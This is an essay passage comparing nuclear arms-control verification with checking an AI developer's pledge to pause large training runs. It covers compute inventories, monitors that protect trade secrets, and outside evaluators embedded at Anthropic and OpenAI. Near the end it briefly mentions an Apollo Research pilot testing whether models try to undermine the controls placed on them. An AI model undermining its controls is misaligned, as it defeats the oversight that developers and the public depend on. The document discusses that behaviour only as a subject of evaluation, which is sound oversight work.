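Steve Fetter, a physicist who had worked on the *Slava*, found a way to estimate total Soviet plutonium production from measurements at a few places. All Soviet plutonium came from reactors with graphite cores. Neutrons slowly change the trace elements in the graphite, so a sample can be used to estimate how much plutonium a reactor has made over its lifetime. An American government laboratory tested the method and found it accurate.

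On the same trip, the Americans visited the plutonium works near Kyshtym in the Urals. Their hosts told them that the Soviet Union had made "a little more" weapon-grade plutonium than the United States, which had made about 100,000 kilograms. The visitors had no way to check this during the visit. They could have checked it with graphite samples, as long as there was no secret reactor, and large reactors are hard to hide. Even a one percent error would matter, because one percent of 100,000 kilograms is enough for about 200 bombs at five kilograms each.

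### A tremor near Novaya Zemlya

The American seismologists had been working in Kazakhstan for about three weeks when, on 1 August 1986, seismometers picked up a disturbance near Novaya Zemlya, the Arctic islands that held the other main Soviet test site. Earthquakes are rare there, so the disturbance raised suspicion of a secret test, nearly a year into the Soviet moratorium.

The station in Kazakhstan was about 2,800 kilometres away, beside a different test site. Even if it showed that Semipalatinsk was quiet, that did not help determine what had happened in the Arctic, and a government that wanted to test secretly would have had good reason to do so elsewhere. Smith writes in *Geosciences* that data from the surrounding region did not settle the matter either. Three scientists at the British Ministry of Defence eventually used records from distant stations to show that the disturbance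 was an earthquake. They published their findings in September 1989, more than two years after the moratorium had ended.

Distant stations are valuable because they record signals from the whole country, including places that its government has not offered to show, but they also miss some explosions. *A Study of Small Explosions and Earthquakes Near the Semipalatinsk Test Site* (Khalturin, Rautian and Richards, 1994) compared the Russian total of 343 underground nuclear explosions at Semipalatinsk with the open scientific literature, which gave good locations for only 282. The gap is about 18 percent, though some of it may come from different ways of counting explosions set off together.

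Using records from 52 stations in and around Central Asia, researchers identified 21 more events that they believed were nuclear explosions. Most were probably smaller than one kiloton. Many distant stations had missed a larger one in February 1965 because a big earthquake in the Aleutian Islands drowned out its signal. A government that wants to rule out secret testing therefore needs nearby stations as well as distant ones.

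### The American renunciation of biological weapons

Biological weapons were much harder to detect from a distance. On 25 November 1969 President Nixon renounced them without asking Moscow for anything in return. He ordered the destruction of the American stocks and limited further work to defence. Three years later both countries signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which banned the weapons but did not provide for inspections. The Soviet Union then secretly expanded its programme, much of it inside Biopreparat, an organisation that officially made vaccines and medicines.

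Writers often say that the Soviets expanded their programme because they did not believe Nixon. The best-known evidence is the memoir of Ken Alibek, a deputy head of Biopreparat who moved to the United States in 1992. He wrote that he and his colleagues thought the Americans had only hidden their work more carefully. But Alibek joined the programme in the mid-1970s, and people who make illegal weapons have an obvious motive for believing that the other side makes them too. His memoir is decent evidence of what Soviet weapons scientists told each other, but weak evidence of what the Politburo believed when it approved the expansion.

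Raymond Garthoff, a former American diplomat, argued that Washington had encouraged the disbelief by using double agents to feed Moscow false reports about American weapons research. The evidence is clearer for nerve gas than for germs. Or Soviet leaders may have believed Nixon and seen a chance to get ahead in a field the United States had abandoned. Because there were no inspections, they could cheat at little risk whether or not they believed him.

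An American invitation to visit a laboratory might not have settled many doubts in 1969. A laboratory that grows bacteria for vaccines uses much of the same equipment as one that grows them for weapons, and a country can move weapons work to another building. A visitor who found nothing suspicious would have learned only about that laboratory at the time of the visit.

British and American specialists did better when they visited four Biopreparat institutes in January 1991, because they knew what to look for. Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of the institutes, had defected to Britain in 1989 and described the programme. The visitors found far more capacity than civilian work seemed to need, and equipment for testing how germs spread through the air. They did not believe their hosts' denials.

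A Soviet team made a return visit to four American sites that December. Alibek was on the team, and later wrote that the trip convinced him the Americans had no offensive programme. By his account, officials in Moscow still wanted a report that said the opposite. Whatever they privately believed, an American threat was useful to them because it justified their own work.

In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the programme had existed. That September Russia, Britain and the United States agreed to further visits, and over the next two years Western teams saw more of the civilian institutes while Russian teams went to pharmaceutical plants in the West. The visits then stopped. Russia never let the other two governments into its military biological laboratories, which they most wanted to see.

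## Whether openness lasts when the rival gives little back

A government that opens itself to a rival unilaterally is not bound by treaty to continue. Critics conclude that one-sided openness lasts only as long as the leader who offered it stays in power. Defenders think its effects on what both sides know and expect persist even after relations worsen.

The largest test came at the end of the Cold War and involved tactical nuclear weapons, which are short-range weapons meant for battlefields and ships. On 27 September 1991, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would unilaterally destroy or withdraw most of its tactical weapons. Gorbachev announced similar unilateral cuts on 5 October. Neither leader offered the other a way to verify them.

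### The withdrawals of 1991

Bush promised to destroy all American nuclear artillery shells and warheads for land-based short-range missiles, and to remove tactical nuclear weapons from surface ships and attack submarines. Gorbachev promised the same and added nuclear mines. He also said he would cut long-range warheads to 5,000, which was 1,000 fewer than the START treaty signed in July 1991 allowed. *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives of 1991-1992* (Koch 2018) dates a second American round to 28 January 1992 and the Russian reply, from Boris Yeltsin, to the next day.

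By Koch's account, the only parts of Bush's package that needed a Soviet answer were a proposal for talks and another for a formal treaty, and Moscow heard about the package just hours before the announcement. Gorbachev could answer quickly because he already wanted much of it. The National Security Archive (2016) points out that Bush was taking up proposals Gorbachev had made years earlier. Soviet officials also calculated how much money the cuts would save, according to History News Network's *Unilateral U.S. nuclear pullback in 1991 matched by rapid Soviet cuts* (2016).

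The Americans had their own reasons for giving up these weapons. A study by the Pentagon's Joint Staff had found nuclear artillery shells expensive, troublesome and largely obsolete, according to NTI, an American nuclear-risk non-profit. Paul Wolfowitz, the Pentagon's policy chief, strongly opposed scrapping them. Then the failed coup against Gorbachev in August convinced Bush that Soviet instability was a serious threat. Bush was giving up weapons his own generals no longer wanted, so the offer did little to prove his sincerity. It still worked, because Moscow wanted the same result and did not need much proof.

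In autumn 1991, CIA analysts calculated in *Soviet Tactical Nuclear Forces and Gorbachev's Nuclear Pledges* that the pledges would eliminate almost 75 percent of Soviet tactical warheads. They doubted Gorbachev's ability to carry them out and expected Moscow to ask for American help.

The lack of verification caused problems later. Yeltsin promised to destroy a third of one type of warhead and half of another without saying how many there were. Suppose analysts estimate that a country has 20,000 warheads, give or take 4,000 (the numbers are invented), and it destroys 15,000 as promised. It has 5,000 left, still give or take 4,000, so the true figure could be anything from 1,000 to 9,000. The uncertainty has grown from 20 percent of the estimate to 80 percent.

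In 2004 an American official complained that Russia had not kept all its promises, and Moscow answered that the promises were gestures of goodwill that created no obligations. In February 2026 Christopher Yeaw, an American assistant secretary of state, was still complaining that no treaty covered Russia's tactical arsenal of up to 2,000 warheads, according to the Associated Press's *US sheds light on its allegation of Chinese nuclear test* (2026).

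Still, the American stockpile fell by half between 1990 and 1994, which Koch calls the largest numerical cut in so short a time. START had taken nine years to negotiate, and if Bush had insisted on inspections for every artillery shell, the Soviet Union would have dissolved before he had an agreement. The cuts have also outlasted the good relations that produced them, because a destroyed warhead is hard to replace. Promises about future weapons have been less durable. In 2023 Congress ordered a new nuclear cruise missile for submarines, a type of weapon Bush had withdrawn from sea.

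### Eisenhower's flights, 47 years late

Bush revived Eisenhower's 1955 Open Skies plan in May 1989, extending it to both sides' allies. Soviet negotiators wanted weaker sensors and the right to close some areas to flights, and they conceded only after the August 1991 coup. NATO countries and members of the former Soviet bloc signed the Open Skies Treaty in Helsinki on 24 March 1992. Russia did not ratify it until 2001, and it came into force on 1 January 2002.

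Each member of the Open Skies Treaty had to accept a yearly quota of flights, 42 for the United States and 42 for Russia and Belarus together. A visiting team gave 72 hours' notice and handed over its route at least 24 hours before take-off. The host could object to the route on grounds of air safety, but not secrecy. Its technicians inspected the cameras beforehand, its officers rode along, and it could insist on supplying the aircraft. The cameras could resolve objects about 30 centimetres across, enough to tell a tank from a lorry. The host and the visitor both kept the pictures, and any other member could buy copies.

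By late 2019 the members had flown more than 1,500 of these missions. Americans had flown over Russia far more often than Russians had flown over the United States.

Satellites explain most of the change since 1955. Khrushchev had wanted to keep the Americans from mapping Soviet territory. By 1992 they had been photographing it from orbit for three decades, so a scheduled flight with Russian officers on board added little that would help an attacker. In terms of Coe and Vaynman's model, monitoring still provided some reassurance, while the security risk it added had shrunk. Countries with no satellites of their own benefited most. By 1992 Moscow had also got used to foreign inspectors at its missile bases.

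Disputes under the Open Skies Treaty were mostly about flights over outlying or border areas. Russia limited flights over Kaliningrad, its territory between Poland and Lithuania, to 500 kilometres, after complaining that a long Polish flight in 2014 had disrupted civil aviation. It also kept aircraft 10 kilometres away from Georgia's two breakaway regions, which it recognises as independent states, because the treaty forbade flights that close to a non-member. The United States retaliated by limiting flights over Hawaii. In 2019 Russia refused part of a flight near a large military exercise. This was more serious because the flights were meant to make such exercises less alarming.

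The first Trump administration withdrew the United States from the Open Skies Treaty on 22 November 2020, and President Joe Biden decided the following May not to rejoin. Russia had meanwhile asked the remaining members to guarantee that they would not pass pictures of its territory to the United States. It did not get the guarantee, and left on 18 December 2021.

A change of leaders and the satellites both mattered here. Satellites already showed much of what the flights would reveal, so Moscow could accept the flights and Washington could drop them without losing much. European governments lost more, but had no vote in Washington's decision.

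### Publishing the number of warheads

The United States has also disclosed the size of its nuclear stockpile without asking for anything in return. In May 2010, the Pentagon published the total along with figures for earlier decades, which peaked at 31,255 warheads in 1967. The totals exclude retired warheads awaiting dismantlement.

| End of September | Warheads | Published |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 5,113 | May 2010 |
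| 2017 | 3,822 | March 2018 |
| 2020 | 3,750 | October 2021 |
| 2023 | 3,748 | July 2024 |

The United States has published its warhead totals irregularly. The first Trump administration refused to release the totals for 2018 and 2019, and the Biden administration released both in 2021. But the Biden administration then published nothing more for almost three years, so changes of president explain only part of the gaps. As of December 2025, the agency in charge of American warheads had not published its annual report on the stockpile, according to *China Signals Continuity in Nuclear Policy Paper* from the Arms Control Association, a Washington group that campaigns for arms control treaties. Britain went further in 2021, when it raised the ceiling on its stockpile and stopped giving figures for the warheads it keeps ready for use.

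Russia and China have never published their warhead totals. China usually says this is because it has far fewer weapons than the two largest nuclear powers, and a small force is safer if nobody knows exactly how small it is. The argument has merit, because an attacker that has located 190 enemy warheads but doesn't know the total can't tell whether ten more are hidden or 200. If the enemy had published a total of 200, the attacker would know that only ten were left to find. A country with 3,700 warheads, many of them on submarines at sea, doesn't take this risk by publishing its total.

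The case weakens as the Chinese arsenal grows. Marco Rubio, the American secretary of state, wrote in February 2026 that China had more than 600 warheads, up from the low 200s in 2020. Such American estimates also mean that China is hiding less than it would like, though they still leave an attacker uncertain.

There is less direct evidence about Russia's reasons. It exchanged figures on long-range weapons with Washington under New START, the 2010 treaty that limited them, so it had no general objection to sharing numbers. But if it published the total number of its warheads, anyone could subtract the long-range ones and roughly estimate the tactical ones, of which it has far more than the United States. The United States has only a few hundred tactical weapons, so the same subtraction reveals little about its arsenal. This explanation is an inference from what Moscow was willing to disclose,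 and confirming it would require records of the internal debate like those from the Soviet period.

### Putin's offer and the end of New START

Openness required by treaty did not last much better. New START allowed the United States and Russia 18 inspections each a year, but both stopped them in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. In February 2023, a year into its full-scale war in Ukraine, Russia suspended its participation and stopped sending data, and the United States then withheld its own. Both still said they were keeping to the limits of 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers.

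On 22 September 2025 President Vladimir Putin offered to observe those limits for a year after the treaty expired, as long as the United States did the same. The proposal covered numbers and would not have brought back the inspectors. Trump said it sounded like a good idea, and in mid-October he was still weighing it, according to the Arms Control Association's *Country Resources*. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026 without a deal.

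Reports differ on what happened around then. Asia Times cites an Axios story that American and Russian negotiators in Abu Dhabi had reached an understanding to keep observing key terms. But the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), published in December, says that Trump turned down Putin's offer and that no negotiations have followed. The later account is more likely to be right about the outcome, and even an informal understanding would have given neither country anything to check.

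Washington's main complaint was about China. Yeaw said perhaps the treaty's "greatest flaw" was that it took no account of China's nuclear build-up, and Rubio called for a new era of arms control that included Beijing. Putin would not have met this objection even if he had also offered inspections. Reagan's officials had similarly answered Gorbachev by pointing to a need that Soviet inspections could not satisfy.

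The refusal seems to have discouraged more offers. In August a source told the Russian newspaper Kommersant (2026), in *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* ("How the American 'Better' Became the Enemy of the Good"), that there was no dialogue and that Moscow saw no point in further initiatives. In late September the Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said that talks should have begun "yesterday", as DeCamp (2026) reports in *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*. By November Russia's military allies formally regretted that nobody had taken up its idea, according to Sputnik's *CSTO Regret That Russia's Idea to Keep Status Quo of New START* (2026). Russian state media have an interest in this account, and a government that wanted to keep the limits could have kept them and invited Washington to follow.

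Presidents Trump, Putin and Xi met for 80 minutes in Shenzhen on 19 November and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The Arms Control Association was unimpressed because the three governments had belonged to a similar dialogue since 2010 without concrete results.

### Test sites under suspicion

Meanwhile, the old dispute over secret tests had resumed. On 6 February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, an American under secretary of state, accused China of carrying out a nuclear test on 22 June 2020, muffling its tests by decoupling, and preparing for tests of hundreds of tons. *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026) reports that the monitoring data settled little. The seismic signal had a magnitude of about 2.75. The international monitoring network can reliably detect explosions of about 500 tons or more, and its director said that these data alone could not establish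 a cause. A Norwegian seismological institute could neither confirm nor refute the accusation.

A rough calculation shows why. If one kiloton gives a magnitude of about 4.25, the signal was 1.5 units weaker. Depending on the slope of the formula, that corresponds to somewhere between 10 and 32 tons in solid rock. Liang cites an American scientific panel's finding that a cavity in hard rock might reduce the apparent yield by a factor of 20 to 40. A muffled test of anywhere from 200 to 1,300 tons could then have produced the signal, and so could a small open explosion or an earthquake. (The formula was never meant for events this small, so these figures show only the range of the doubt.)

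Seismic stations closer to the site would reduce the uncertainty. According to the Associated Press, Yeaw claimed that China had refused to allow stations as close to its Lop Nur test site as those the United States allows near its own site in Nevada. If Yeaw is right, China has clearly not matched American openness. China's ambassador called the accusation unfounded and a pretext for new American tests. Trump had given him some grounds for calling it a pretext in October 2025 by ordering tests "on an equal basis" with other countries.

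Proposals to open the test sites predate the accusation. Kimball (2026) recalls in *The CTBT at 30* that campaigners suggested voluntary openness at the sites in 2005 and that some governments called the idea premature. In 2023 Jill Hruby, who ran the American warhead agency, proposed that the United States, Russia and China bring radiation detectors to each other's subcritical experiments, which compress plutonium with ordinary explosives without starting a self-sustaining chain reaction. In May 2026 France, Britain and the United States called for talks on measures that would help detect tests "of any yield".

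Hruby's idea is practical because subcritical and supercritical experiments behave differently. Let *k* be the average number of new fissions that each fission causes. If *k* is 0.9, the chain dies out after about ten fissions in all (1/(1 − 0.9) = 10). If *k* is 1.1, a single fission leads to about 13,800 in the hundredth generation alone (1.1¹⁰⁰). A neutron counter in the room could tell these apart, while a seismometer outside might detect neither. The counter would not help with a test in a tunnel that the host had not mentioned. For such tests, Kimball suggests extra seismic stations on or near the old test ranges.

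All these proposals were conditional, and China and Russia have not accepted them. But in October 2026 CNN reported that Chinese officials had themselves raised the idea of reciprocal visits to nuclear sites earlier in the year. Guancha (2026) relays in *美媒：中美正讨论互访核设施可能性* ("US Media: China and the US Discuss Possible Visits to Nuclear Facilities") that the two sides had discussed American national laboratories, their Chinese equivalents and possibly test sites. The talks were informal, Reuters could not confirm them, and Beijing had not commented.

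Chinese officials still refuse any discussion that might limit their build-up, according to Sputnik's Chinese service. This reverses the Soviet position of 1955, because Moscow wanted disarmament before it would allow inspection, while Beijing seems willing to consider some inspection as long as disarmament stays off the agenda. China may give up little by offering this. In March it showed diplomats from nearly 20 countries a nuclear plant in Chongqing that it had already retired.

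The United States is trying to get better at recognising muffled nuclear tests from afar rather than relying on an invitation. *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) describes an American experiment with ordinary explosives that should help.

### Habits or lost leverage

Critics of one-sided openness argue that it wastes leverage. A government that has already allowed seismic stations near Nevada cannot offer them in exchange for stations near Lop Nur. China learned a harsher lesson from its own openness. The Foreign Service Journal (2026) recounts that after scientific exchanges began in the late 1970s, a Chinese physicist arranged for American weapons scientists and intelligence staff to visit nearly all of China's nuclear weapon facilities, including Lop Nur. The visitors learned about the depth and geology of the test tunnels,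 which seismologists need to know to estimate a yield, and the United States later used this information. Nothing shows that China now refuses the stations because of this memory, but it would be an understandable reason.

However, leverage is worth keeping only if the rival might one day pay for it. A government should hold back an act of openness only when

*πG* > *B*

where *π* is the chance that the rival will trade for it later, *G* is the value of what the rival would give, and *B* is the benefit of opening up now. With *G* at 10 and *B* at 1 (again invented), it should wait if the chance of a trade is 30 percent and go ahead if the chance is 5 percent.

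The United States seems very unlikely to get anything in return for disclosing its warhead totals. Neither Moscow nor Beijing has offered anything for the American number, and independent analysts had estimated it to within about a hundred warheads before the Pentagon published it. Publication therefore corrected only a small error, and was more useful for letting American diplomats show other countries that the arsenal was shrinking. There is a better case for asking for something in return for access to test sites, because governments have traded it before, in the joint experiment of 1988 and the protocol of 1990.

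The evidence on whether habits of openness last is mixed. Official nuclear security work between the United States and China has stopped, but NTI (2026) reports that specialists from both countries met in July at the centre near Beijing that their governments had opened together ten years earlier. Moscow, however, ended inspections, data exchanges and flights when relations collapsed over Ukraine, despite three decades of practice. These habits seem to survive more easily among specialists than among the officials who decide what the specialists may see.

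The longest-lasting practice, an informal halt to nuclear testing, is one that rivals matched. Weitz, an analyst at the Hudson Institute in Washington, notes that every nuclear power except North Korea has kept to it for several decades. The halt depends on each country believing that the others are observing it too, and the dispute over Lop Nur has weakened that belief in Washington. According to Kimball, the US nuclear warhead agency planned in February 2026 to carry out Trump's testing order before the end of 2028.

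## How far the lessons carry over to AI

Suppose a leading AI developer announces that it will train no model above a stated size for a year, and invites outsiders to check. A rival would have much the same doubts that governments had about nuclear tests. It would wonder what the developer was giving up and what it might be doing in secret. The rival might also want to keep training regardless of the answers.

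Nuclear history is a good guide to checking a developer's promise to stop large training runs, because the largest runs need so many chips and so much electricity that they are hard to hide. It is less helpful on how to protect the developer's secrets during an inspection. Inspectors who look closely enough to confirm that a developer has stopped may also learn how it builds its models, and its competitors could soon use that knowledge.

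No leading developer has gone as far as this. In autumn 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI, two leading American developers, let in outside researchers to study their risks. Anthropic also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks.

### What a promise to stop would cover

One way to measure the size of a training run is to count the arithmetic operations it takes. If *L* is the limit, *n* the number of chips and *r* the useful operations each chip performs per second, a run that reaches the limit takes

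days = *L* / (86,400 × *n* × *r*)

Suppose the limit is 10²⁷ operations and each chip manages 4 × 10¹⁴ a second (round numbers, chosen for illustration):

- 300,000 chips reach the limit in about 96 days.
- 100,000 chips take about 289 days.
- 10,000 chips take almost eight years.

The developer is in effect promising not to use a very large cluster in one particular way. If each chip and its cooling draw 1.5 kilowatts, the 300,000 chips need 450 megawatts, about the output of a medium-sized power station.

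How much a developer gives up by keeping the promise depends on what it would have done otherwise. A company that was waiting for a new data centre gives up little, just as the Soviets gave up little when they stopped testing in March 1958 at the end of a test series. A developer can also use its idle chips to serve paying customers, an option that an idle test site does not offer.

### Why large training runs are hard to hide

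Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, calls a large training run "a reasonably visible industrial event". It needs chips, power and coordination, and it leaves evidence before the model is finished. Daley, the chief AI officer at Canada's Western University, imagines an agreement in which the United States and China declare every run above a threshold in advance. Laboratories and cloud providers would keep records they could not secretly alter, and a jointly governed office would check the records against chip inventories.

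That agreement would only give warning of large runs, which Daley thinks is easier to accept than a cap. But the same evidence could help verify a promise to stop. If the developer owns a million chips and inspectors cannot account for 1 percent of them, those 10,000 chips would take almost eight years to complete a forbidden run. If inspectors cannot account for 10 percent, those 100,000 chips could complete one within a year. A good inventory would therefore do much to verify the promise without anyone reading the developer's code. It would have to include chips the developer rents, possibly abroad.

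Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, found no known major failures in the strongest nuclear verification systems, but weaker earlier systems did fail. International inspectors used to concentrate on the nuclear sites that governments had declared, and they repeatedly missed secret ones. Iraq nearly built a bomb despite the inspections. Similarly, when an AI developer chooses which data centres to show, outsiders are left unsure about the rest.

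Baker still argued that, with enough preparation, the main difficulties of checking AI chips would be no worse than those nuclear negotiators had managed. Researchers would first have to develop ways to inspect chips without exposing the data on them. Governments would also need a limited system they could expand later, since the strong nuclear systems had all grown out of weak ones. Washington and Moscow, for example, inspected medium-range missiles before long-range ones. Baker wrote when governments gave AI security a fairly low priority, and he thought they might accept more expensive checks once the risks became pressing.

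*Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2023), the proceedings of a workshop that OpenAI organised with the University of California, also argues for starting small. It recommends voluntary steps, such as crisis hotlines and sharing incident reports, which governments could easily change and later turn into formal rules.

Scientists can also test verification methods before anyone negotiates a treaty. Daley's example is the Group of Scientific Experts, which spent two decades developing and testing ideas later used in the verification system of the 1996 test ban treaty. He thinks AI researchers would need much shorter cycles, perhaps beginning with unofficial exercises. The Kazakh seismic stations are an encouraging precedent for moving quickly, because the first one opened six weeks after the agreement in Moscow. The developer could use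 its year without large runs to let engineers try out monitors on one real cluster and measure both what the monitors detect and what information they expose.

### Shared machines and trade secrets

A quiet seismometer near a nuclear test site is evidence that nobody is testing, but a developer that has stopped its largest training runs will still have busy data centres, because the same chips are also used to answer customers' questions, run smaller experiments and possibly do military work. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, contrast this with the nerve agent sarin, which has no civilian use. Inspectors who find sarin have found a violation, but if they find a cluster running at full power, they still have to work out what it is computing.

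To do so, they might ask how the chips connect to each other, how heavily the developer uses them, and what data moves between them. According to Daley, the answers could also reveal where a country's computing bottlenecks are, which buildings support national security work, and how a laboratory organises its most valuable process. This is Coe and Vaynman's trade-off between transparency and security, but it involves commercial secrets as well as military ones.

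Eisenhower proposed Open Skies in 1955 expecting to learn more than he revealed, whereas a leading AI developer that invited a competitor to inspect it would expect to reveal more than it learned. This disadvantage makes the invitation more convincing, because an insincere company would be very reluctant to make it, but also makes any company less likely to offer one.

Daley suggests a design rule he calls filterability. Monitors should separate the answer about compliance from everything else, and the inspected side should be able to check what the monitors collected, kept and passed on. Engineers did something similar in the 1980s with the sensor that could detect a banned missile at a factory gate. Computing records are harder to contain, because analysts can combine them with satellite pictures, job advertisements and published research, or store them until better software can extract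 more from them. Daley admits that nobody knows whether such filtering would work against a hostile government.

He also thinks the difficulties make each other worse. A developer that fears spying hands over less data. Politicians who dislike the agreement then point to the remaining uncertainty and demand stricter checks, which makes the developer more afraid of spying. In the nuclear argument over decoupling, opponents of a test ban similarly picked the assumptions most favourable to a cheat. Daley therefore wants experts to test possible evasions in advance, using agreed methods and publishing ranges of uncertainty. That would help only if both sides trusted the experts.

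Nuclear inspectors could rely on physical measurements that other experts could repeat. In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) argue that AI has no comparable method for detecting dangerous behaviour before it happens. This is a strong objection to any treaty that limits what models can do. It is a weaker objection to a limit on size, because inspectors can count chips and measure electricity use.

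### When a limit on size stops meaning much

A developer could keep its promise to the letter and still build a much better model. As methods improve, a run of a given size produces more. If researchers halve the computation needed for a given result every *h* months, then after *t* months a run at the limit is worth as much as an earlier run of size

*L* × 2^(*t*/*h*)

With *h* at six months (again invented), a run of 10²⁷ operations at the end of the year would be equivalent to a run of 4 × 10²⁷ at the start. To hold its models to the same standard, the developer would have to cut the limit to a quarter of its original value over the year. Nuclear negotiators did not have this problem with the 150-kiloton limit, because a kiloton is the same amount of energy whoever designed the bomb.

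Daley adds that some models gain abilities without a new training run, by using more computation on each answer. He still defends a limit on training in the near term because a large run gives early warning, but he expects that monitors will have to keep changing what they watch. Andersson Sundén and colleagues point out that inspection rules written for chemical weapons in 1997 still largely work, while AI changes substantially every six to 24 months. A one-year promise partly avoids this problem because the developer can redefine the limit before renewing it.

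The rules would also need to expose violations quickly. A government that discovers a secret nuclear test can respond before the rival has built many weapons from the results. If inspectors discover a forbidden training run only after it ends, the developer may already have copied the model, so Daley would not count the discovery as a warning.

### What a leader might expect to lose

If the developer is nine months ahead of its nearest rival, both normally progress at the same speed, and only the developer stops for the year, it will end the year three months behind. A company might accept that if it expected the lead to change hands often anyway, but it would be far less willing if it believed that whoever was ahead at a certain moment would stay ahead permanently.

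Daley thinks the nuclear comparison is limited mainly because countries may expect more from a lead in AI. Some Cold War agreements depended on each side accepting that the other could destroy it, so neither expected a small lead to be decisive. In AI, a country that is behind might welcome a warning system, but a leader that expects a lasting advantage has no reason to join one.

Better inspections can't make stopping attractive to an AI leader that thinks it is about to win, even if they confirm that its rival has stopped. Such a leader's reluctance resembles the Reagan administration's position on nuclear testing more than its fear of Soviet cheating.

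The treaty record also suggests that technical need does not determine how much inspection governments accept. In *Trust but Quantify*, Wan, Miars and colleagues scored 31 arms control agreements from 0 to 100 for the strictness of their verification. The 1991 START treaty on long-range weapons scored about 59 and the Biological Weapons Convention about 19, although biological weapons are also dangerous. Treaties on more dangerous weapons scored about 14 points higher on average, but politics better explained the exceptions. Wan and colleagues expect AI rules to rely on reporting and on checks made only when something triggers them, because deep access to systems and training data would be much harder to get.

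The scores depend on the weights given to six features of each treaty, so small differences mean little. A collection of signed treaties also leaves out every offer that a rival refused, so it is better evidence about how to design inspections than about how to win a rival's consent.

### Outside assessors in 2026

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on AI companies to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he wrote that Anthropic was "unilaterally committing" to give outside evaluators ongoing access like that of its employees. He called this the key step in verifying any promise to slow down, and urged governments to require other companies to do the same. Unlike Open Skies, the commitment was unconditional.

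Anthropic began carrying it out the following month. The first team to get this access came from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, according to *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Anthropic said it could not publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious users or reveal commercial information about computing and training. Evaluators would instead see the evidence and publish their conclusions.

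In a report on 5 November, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), which summarizes the findings, gives the range of uncertainty as roughly 1.3 to 3 times. That range is somewhat narrower than the factor-of-two uncertainty the American government once attached to its estimates of Soviet nuclear yields.

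The access also exposed a difference between Anthropic's public and private statements that someone with only the public report could not have found. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the company's public risk report in August said AI had sped up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2", while the private version put the central estimate just below two and added that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

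METR's willingness to publish that finding answers part of an earlier criticism. In September, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argued that METR was too small and too close to the industry. Some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it works from a research centre that also houses people from AI laboratories. Gyges also objected that Anthropic could take away any authority METR had. That remains true even after an unwelcome report, because Anthropic invited METR and could presumably ask it to leave, as the Soviet government could close the Kazakh stations.

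OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors in November. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names them as the AI research groups METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a plan for six people to work inside OpenAI for four months to find out whether its models try to undermine the controls on them. OpenAI agreed that they could explain publicly what limits it placed on their work. Another team will spend six weeks on site reviewing OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

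None of these arrangements is an offer of restraint. An assessor can confirm that a company tests its models carefully even if the company is training them as fast as it can, and METR found that Anthropic was speeding up. The arrangements are more useful as practice for checking a year-long promise. Outsiders would need to talk to staff, read internal records and publish what they found, and the companies are now learning how to let them.

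### Who a rival would believe

Cold War rivals usually checked each other's compliance themselves. In the arms control agreements that Andersson Sundén and colleagues examined, the parties to two-country treaties used their own inspectors 95 percent of the time. By that standard, a Chinese developer or government would want its own inspectors in an American developer's data centre and would not accept a Californian nonprofit's assurances instead. The American developer would be more reluctant to admit those inspectors than any others.

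An international body is the obvious compromise. In treaties with many members, inspectors from international or other institutions did the inspecting about 47 percent of the time, and they used remote monitoring eight or nine times as often as governments that inspected each other. Andersson Sundén and colleagues therefore propose a new organisation that would continuously monitor power use, chip exports and cloud computing, and send inspectors when something looked wrong.

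An agency inspecting AI companies would have trouble hiring the people best able to spot a disguised training run. Inspectors at the nuclear and chemical weapons agencies earn about $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at AI companies may earn between $500,000 and $3 million. People with the right skills would have a strong financial reason to work for the companies instead of inspecting them.

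### Redactions and switched-off seismometers

According to the opening note of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR kept the right to disclose the removal and whether its findings depended on the missing material, and it published a table of what it could and could not discuss.

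This is a little like the rule that shut down the Kazakh seismic stations around each announced Soviet test. In both cases the host decided what outsiders could have, but the outsiders could at least tell the public what was missing. Disclosing a gap is much better than hiding it, because readers then know which conclusions to treat with caution.

Unlike the seismologists in Kazakhstan, who never recorded the tests, METR's researchers saw the evidence before Anthropic removed it from the report, so they could base their conclusions on it. But instruments in Norway and elsewhere could pick up many of the explosions that the Kazakh stations missed. Other outsiders have no similar way to observe a company's internal research from a distance, so they have to trust METR.

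Anthropic said the redactions removed information that could speed up other AI developers. An offer of restraint would have to persuade those same developers, and the redactions leave them with less evidence to judge it by. Shoker and colleagues had hoped that companies could share safety research freely because it is separate from research into better performance. That may hold for some safety tests, but evidence of how fast a company is progressing seems to reveal part of how it makes that progress.

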